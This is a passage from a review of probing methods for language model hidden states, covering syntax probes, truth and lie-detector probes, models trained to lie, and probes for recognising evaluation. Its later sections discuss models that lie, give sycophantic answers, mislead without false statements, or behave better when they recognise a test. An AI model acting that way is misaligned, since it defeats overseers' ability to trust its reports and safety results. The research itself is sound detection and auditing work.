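Hewitt and Liang's advice was to prefer probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the reverse. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

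$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the hidden state is known, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. This loss can't be lower than $H(T\mid R)$, so each probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Under this definition, the hidden states can encode the structure even if the probe has learned the task.

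Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control tasks give each word a single random tag, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, because it is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a sentence's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided that every sentence produces distinct hidden states. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT, and it would get the same result from an untrained network with distinct hidden states. They conclude that researchers should work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted, which many users of simple probes already cared about.

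They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five. In some of the others the estimated gain was negative, which the theory rules out, so the probes were far from perfect. BERT gave more information about the type of dependency link in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. That maximum was in English, where the total was 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 remained given the fastText vector and 0.45 given BERT's. BERT therefore removed more than half of the uncertainty that the context-free fastText vectors had left, though the gain was small relative to the total.

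*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states by counting the bits needed to send those labels. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on them, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, since labels to which the probe assigns high probability take few bits to send. They retrain the probe after every batch. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

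Suppose there are 100 labels of two kinds, and Alice sends the first 10 at one bit each. If the probe learns the pattern from these 10 and gives each later label a probability of 0.9, each later label takes $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits, for a total of about 24 bits. If the probe learns the pattern only after 50 labels, the first 50 take one bit each and the total is about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the labels were easier to extract in the first case.

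Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to send. Of ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter description length. Description length was also more reliable, since changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by description length.

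This largely addresses the worry about capacity, because researchers no longer have to pick the probe's size by hand. It does not solve the other two problems, since labels can still take few bits to transmit because word meanings predict them, or because the hidden states encode a property that the model never uses.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposed judging probes on the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, since a researcher can game either measure alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the premise of control tasks. Its method, which gets the tags by prompting the model, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. High accuracy on random labels may therefore reflect the representations as well as the probe.

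### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks and description-length measures both remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words as its control, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures description length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Assigning random labels to each word would not address this problem. One control instead shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one was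 higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, retested the structural probe on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. It still found syntactic links far more accurately than simple baselines, and a word's predictability hardly affected the probe's accuracy. They suggest that the probe should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. This is in tension with the nonsense-word results but does not refute them, because unexpected words, unlike invented ones, still have meanings.

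Word order was a bigger problem, because the probe tended to link nearby words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and for the deepest links in ordinary text the probe did no better than raw distances between hidden states. An extended version, which also learns the direction and type of each link, lost accuracy more slowly as the words moved apart. Part of the bias therefore comes from how researchers train the probe rather than from the models' hidden states.

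## Probes said to find what a model knows to be true

Researchers have also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The training labels mark whether each statement is true, but the probes are usually said to find what the model represents as true. Suppose a model has picked up the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it reads a story in which Alice insists that the capital is Melbourne. A probe could track the correct answer (Canberra), the answer the model represents as true (Sydney), or the answer Alice believes (Melbourne). These are the same on most test questions, so accuracy does not show which one the probe tracks.

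### Answering questions without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to find the knowledge a model holds independently of what it says. They avoided labels because people cannot always supply correct ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

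1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and store the hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this normalisation, a probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising the average over all pairs of

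$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The method answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and comparing the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy.

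They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about short passages. The averages below leave out one model whose training data included most of the datasets. GPT-J was the only model built like current chatbots.

| Method | Average | GPT-J | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% | 56.0% | 80.4% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 61.7% | 82.1% |
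| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% | 78.1% | 89.8% |

To separate what the model knows from what it outputs, the CCS paper put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model knew answers it did not give, but the unusual format may also have lowered its accuracy, since a footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The scoring also used true answers throughout, so a probe that accurately reflected the model's mistakes would have been marked wrong on them.

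### Why a perfect loss settles nothing

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe that reports this feature has zero CCS loss. If the feature is $h(q)$, which is 0 or 1, the probe sets $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The two values add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

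In the invented example below, each cell gives $p^+$ and $p^-$. Alice wrongly believes that sharks are mammals.

| Question | Truth | Truth, with some doubt | "Is it about an animal?" | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
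| Average loss | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The probe that detects animals has a lower loss than the one that answers every question correctly with some doubt. A program that reaches zero loss has done exactly what the specification asks, so implementation fidelity cannot decide between the columns. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Flipping both probabilities on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. (The original term does not. If a probe has to give every text the same probability, it does best with 0.4.)

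The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and training may not find it. CCS would still work if truth were always the easiest feature to find, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film-review prompt and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS classified the reviews well without the added words, but its accuracy fell to 50% with them. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word perfectly.

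In a more realistic version, the prompt called Alice an expert and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs either. The prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could succeed by checking whether the two words matched. A third experiment made this harder by leaving Alice's answer to the final question out of the prompt. Alice sorted texts by topic but, as an anti-capitalist, refused to say "company". On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while on other texts they were mostly correct. Two simpler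 methods, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, still gave mostly correct answers about companies.

PCA does not use negation, yet Burns and colleagues found it almost as accurate as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%). Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency condition adds little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt at a fix, describes the problem similarly. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, and CCS then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

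One reply is that few features behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and believers in various superstitions would help a model predict internet text, and all of these beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge.

### Probes that fail on "not"

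Training on correct labels prevents a probe from settling on "Banana", but the probe can still learn something that merely accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B, which has 33 billion parameters. They trained it on several topics, tested it on another, and then tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies at the last layer:

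| Topic | Ordinary sentences | Negated sentences | Negated, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so 40.8% is worse than guessing. A probe that detects whether words belong together would produce this result, because "earth" and "sun" go together with or without "not". For the last column, the training data even included the ordinary versions of the test sentences. A weakness in the model could explain part of the failure, since a probe cannot detect a distinction between true and false sentences that the model does not represent.

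Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on pairs of ordinary and negated sentences. At layer 56 of 60, the loss was only 0.003, but the accuracy was 56.8%. The probe gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. The normalisation should have prevented this, but the published figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences between the two groups that remain after normalisation removes their averages. The researchers report similar results from the other variants they tried.

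### What would count as a belief

More negated sentences in the training data might fix this fault. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that others would remain, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is clear to them. For such sentences, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" and "believed by person X". Consistency does not separate these properties either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not, also equals 1.

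A probe could predict truth perfectly without detecting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Someone could forecast prices accurately by reversing his advice, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor uses them when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern in the hidden states to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

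As with the syntax probes, high accuracy supports only the first condition, and testing the second requires an intervention. The third condition separates a model's belief from the truth. If a model has mistakenly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that validly measures belief should mark that statement as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth might help a language model predict text, much as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They are replying to critics who hold that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how truth tracking could develop in a one-layer transformer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements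 with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, which improved its predictions. This makes truth representations plausible in larger models, though the other statements in a text are also evidence of how reliable its writer is.

### Directions that transfer and change answers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the best early case that models represent truth. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were over 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words, which word associations specific to one topic cannot explain.

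Their data also separated truth from plausibility. For ordinary statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements like these. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, since a feature such as close association then predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other.

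For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on $D$, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

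If $D$ averages −0.8 on false statements and 0.8 on true ones, an edit that raises false statements to 0.4 has an effect of $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. These are results for the 13-billion model:

| Training data | How the direction was found | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference between the averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
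| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between the averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods for finding a direction were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy was a poor guide to how much a direction influenced the output. The direction in the last row came from text without factual claims, yet it made the model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the truth direction did, which is a problem for the interpretation. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 on these translations, so this intervention cannot separate the two. Repeating it on negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89, would be more informative. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

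Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failures in 2024 with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whatever their form, while the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced both through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. A probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. Its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it handled both kinds in the middle layers.

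At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. A probe can therefore fail on "not" because it reads too early a layer. Truth also became decodable at later layers for arithmetic and counting, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that took several steps to check. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, train a probe with more than two classes, whereas CCS has a confidence term that pushes every answer towards yes or no.

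### Lie detectors and role-play

Many recent probes are built to detect lies, usually defined as statements that the speaker believes to be false. When a model plays a role, it is unclear whether the model's belief or the character's counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to act as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 replies. They defined the model's own belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A flat-earther's "The Earth is flat" therefore counts as a lie, even though the character believes it.

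In the first test, each false reply followed its character's prompt and each true reply followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put both replies after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a nuisance:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples made the false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt said, for instance, that Nora privately believes $7 \times 6 = 13$.
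- **Compliance:** the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and for a new one.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
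| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes did well in the first test, but they tended to rank "[11]" above "(13)", so they had partly learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if every training example gives the answer its instructions call for, the examples don't determine whether a probe should track truth or the prescribed answer. The probe may then fail on new data even though truth remains linearly decodable.

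The new probe was trained partly on prompts that required the wrong answer, so its perfect score on compliance is expected. Its score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no such characters. Unknown nuisances probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three nuisance tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt. The dataset also cannot be used to separate truth from the model's belief, because von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the assistant got wrong.

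A probe's success on new topics is weak evidence that it detects truth if the same confound is present in those topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography detected its lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie followed a prompt that began with a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, but the probes missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but a probe trained on one kind may not find it.

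### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models whose false statements came from training instead of a prompt. Such a model might believe what it says or produce it as a reflex. They found little evidence that models in seven existing families of this kind believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 new ones that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The denial is a lie whatever the user's gender, so this example separates the model's belief from the truth.

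Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors generally did better on lies requested in a prompt when the model was more capable. The three detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies, and is 0.5 by chance. The medians for these three detectors were between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies by the corresponding original models.

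| Detector | Trained liars |
|---|---|
| Two earlier detectors, one using hidden states and one using output probabilities | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.65 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last result is partly an artefact, since Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They describe the difficulty as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes. They conclude that current detectors might be useful alongside other auditing tools, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

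They also found an implementation error in an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. The published code set the threshold incorrectly, and after the correction the probe caught 73.2%.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) makes a narrower claim, about detecting statements that a model makes while believing them false, whether or not it intends to deceive. It can infer the belief from evidence in the conversation, such as a tool's output that contradicts what the model then tells the user. This criterion can be checked without a confession from the model, but it assumes that the model took in the evidence. The paper reports that probes for such falsehoods catch many of the most salient kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage. However, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*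 (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, which even a perfect truth probe would miss.

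## Concept probes that respond to something correlated with the concept

The truth probes that partly tracked compliance or likelihood were trained on data in which truth was correlated with those properties. The same problem can arise with any concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured its extent for simpler concepts, such as a person's occupation, where an edit can change the correlated property without changing the rest of the text.

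Klein starts with two scores that accuracy cannot tell apart. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, let $T$ be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let the nuisance $N$ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The scores are

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, they come out as follows:

| Biography | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0 | 0 |
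| Male nurse | 0 | 0.5 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores are higher for every surgeon than for every nurse, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing "he" to "she" throughout a biography does not change $s_1$ and lowers $s_2$ by 0.5. Any $\alpha$ below 1 gives the same ranking of surgeons over nurses, so testing on more biographies would never reveal the difference.

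### Measuring the response to a nuisance

To expose it, Klein edits the text and defines the counterfactual nuisance score

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in the score when an edit flips only } N}{\text{average score when } T=1 \;-\; \text{average score when } T=0}.$$

The sign is positive if the score moves towards the class that co-occurred with the new value of $N$ in training. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and 1 means they shift the score as far as changing the occupation would.

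The denominator comes from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. For $s_2$ it is $1.25 - 0.25 = 1$, so $\text{CF}_N$ is 0.5. If 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses women, the denominator would grow to $1.45 - 0.05 = 1.4$, and the same probe would seem less sensitive, at 0.36. Klein also reports the average absolute change, because increases and decreases can cancel in an ordinary average.

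The experiments cover four main settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edit | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the comments on the food | 41% of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" became "fails" | 58% of 1,427 |
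| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" became "I would recommend" | 68% of 1,083 |

Two language models compared each pair of texts without being told which one had been edited or what was meant to change. Klein kept a pair only if both models rated the target as unchanged and the edited text as no less fluent. Both also had to rate the nuisance as changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms to show how far a score moves when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

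For each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on Gemma-2-9B, one for each combination of seven layers and ten fitting procedures. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of texts in the correlated training data and in half of those in the decorrelated data. The 90% figure is realistic for the biographies, since 85% of the surgeons in the original collection are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

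### Equally accurate probes

For probes trained on correlated data, Klein counted a probe as equivalent to the most accurate one if a statistical test indicated that their AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other.

| Setting | Best AUROC, Qwen | Equivalent probes, Qwen | Their $\text{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\text{CF}_N$ of equivalent probes, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
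| Occupation, with gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion, with negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion, with first person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

A researcher choosing among the 65 occupation probes by accuracy could therefore end up with one that barely responds to gender or one that responds 42% as much to a change of gender as to a change of occupation. Small differences in accuracy don't reliably show which probes are less sensitive to the nuisance feature, since the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. On Gemma, more accurate probes tended to respond less to food in the restaurant reviews but more to gender in the biographies.

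A probe can pass a test of its response to the target concept and still respond to a correlated one. When people rewrote the comments on the service, the most accurate service probes all moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between the classes, as a service probe should, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

In the Amazon reviews, negation is naturally related to opinion, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation, with a median $\text{CF}_N$ of 0.12 to 0.17 against 0.05 to 0.06. Part of this gap comes from the edits, because removing a negation can sharpen an opinion ("not good" becomes "bad") and push the score the other way. The gap is smaller when measured as an increase over decorrelated training, at 0.11 to 0.16 for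 the first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Even so, a researcher who looks only for nuisances that naturally accompany a concept will miss those that a particular training set introduces.

### What decorrelated training removes

Klein also generated artificial hidden states of the form $h = Tu + Nv + \text{noise}$, where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1. This model shows where nuisance sensitivity comes from. Suppose $N$ matches $T$ in a share $\rho$ of the training texts, and a probe takes the difference between the two class averages as its direction $w$. Then

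$$w = u + (2\rho - 1)\,v.$$

Flipping $N$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$, and flipping $T$ changes it by $w \cdot u$. If $c$ is the cosine between $u$ and $v$, the ratio is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{c + (2\rho-1)}{1 + (2\rho-1)\,c}.$$

With perpendicular directions and $\rho = 0.9$, this gives 0.8, close to the roughly 0.75 that Klein measured in the simulation. With $\rho = 0.5$, it gives $c$. Decorrelating the training data therefore removes the sensitivity that the data caused, but not the part due to overlap between the two directions.

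The real probes behaved similarly. After decorrelated training, $\text{CF}_N$ for the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and Amazon reviews. In the restaurant reviews it still reached 0.28 on Qwen, where the directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Perhaps the model represents both mainly as general satisfaction. If so, relabelling the training texts could not produce a pure measure of service. The overlap affected logistic regression much less than it affected the difference of averages.

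A researcher who has labels for the nuisance can use them to select a probe, which takes less work than editing texts. Klein scored each probe on development texts in which target and nuisance conflict, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons, and picked the best. Klein also tried including among the candidates probes trained on hidden states from which the nuisance's directions had been deleted. The table gives the average $\text{CF}_N$ of the chosen probe on Qwen, after correlated training.

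| Setting | Most accurate probe | Best ordinary probe on conflicting texts | Best when erased probes also compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, with gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Opinion, with negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion, with first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

This selection method lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. A good result on conflicting texts is not enough to show that a probe is valid, because a score that simply reversed the nuisance would also classify all of them correctly.

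The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. For the restaurant reviews, the only texts with human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, but two further language models judged that 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. Klein's main results held up when the filter was looser or relied on one judge. The results cover only linear probes on two models of modest size, and only nuisances that someone had already identified. They show what a score tracks in the text, but not what the model does with the information.

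Some nuisances may be impossible to change without also changing the concept. In an additional setting, Klein tried to change which group a comment mentions without changing how toxic it is. The judges rejected most of these swaps because they changed the claim, as happens when the group is replaced in a sentence about a baker discriminating against a gay couple. Klein could still test the probes on the conflicting texts. After correlated training, the most accurate toxicity probes tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

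### Probes for recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make safety results misleading, so developers look for signs of this awareness, usually by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about tests. Such remarks can become rarer even as recognition improves. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude Opus after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. The newer version identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases and the older one in 12.5%, but the newer version mentioned being evaluated without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

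A probe might detect that a model recognizes a test even when the model's output does not mention one. The usual method compares prompts that describe a test, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", with prompts that describe ordinary use, such as "You are talking to a real user:". The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the component of its hidden state along that direction.

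In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on 400 prompts from a standard dataset, labelled as testing or deployment. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They took this as evidence that the probe was not exploiting superficial cues. The probe also classified most prompts from several deception tests as test-like.

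They noticed, though, that prompts with high test scores tended to be more structured, and that the probe sometimes scored users' maths questions as tests. Prompt format is a plausible confounder because the testing prompts in such datasets come largely from benchmarks, with lettered options and fixed templates, while the deployment prompts come from people chatting. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the words in the same 400 prompts. It reached 0.993, using words such as "choices" for testing and "write" or "me" for deployment. This does not prove that the probe used these words, since the classifier, unlike the probe, was trained on the labels. But the baseline of length and special characters was too weak to rule that out.

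### Format as nuisance and as clue

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design on Llama 3.1 8B to separate a prompt's format from its purpose. The usual contrast is between benchmark questions and users' chat requests. To fill the other two groups, a language model rewrote chat requests as benchmark items, and opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test stood in for conversational evaluation. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast alone and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

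| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test lines | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the chat requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the template rather than to the style.

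This is strong evidence that the usual training produces a format detector, but there is much weaker evidence that training on all four groups produces an awareness detector. The second probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources. An opening line from a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so a probe that flags every such line has probably learned to recognise the dataset.

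It is also unclear what the 94.5% means. Gender is clearly distinct from occupation, but a model may well use a prompt's format as evidence that it is being tested. If a user's question arrives as a multiple-choice item with four options, the model might classify it as an exam question. A probe that then indicates a test is wrong about the prompt's origin but right about how the model classified it. Labels based on origin cannot distinguish such a probe from one that responds to the template whether or not the model draws any conclusion from it.

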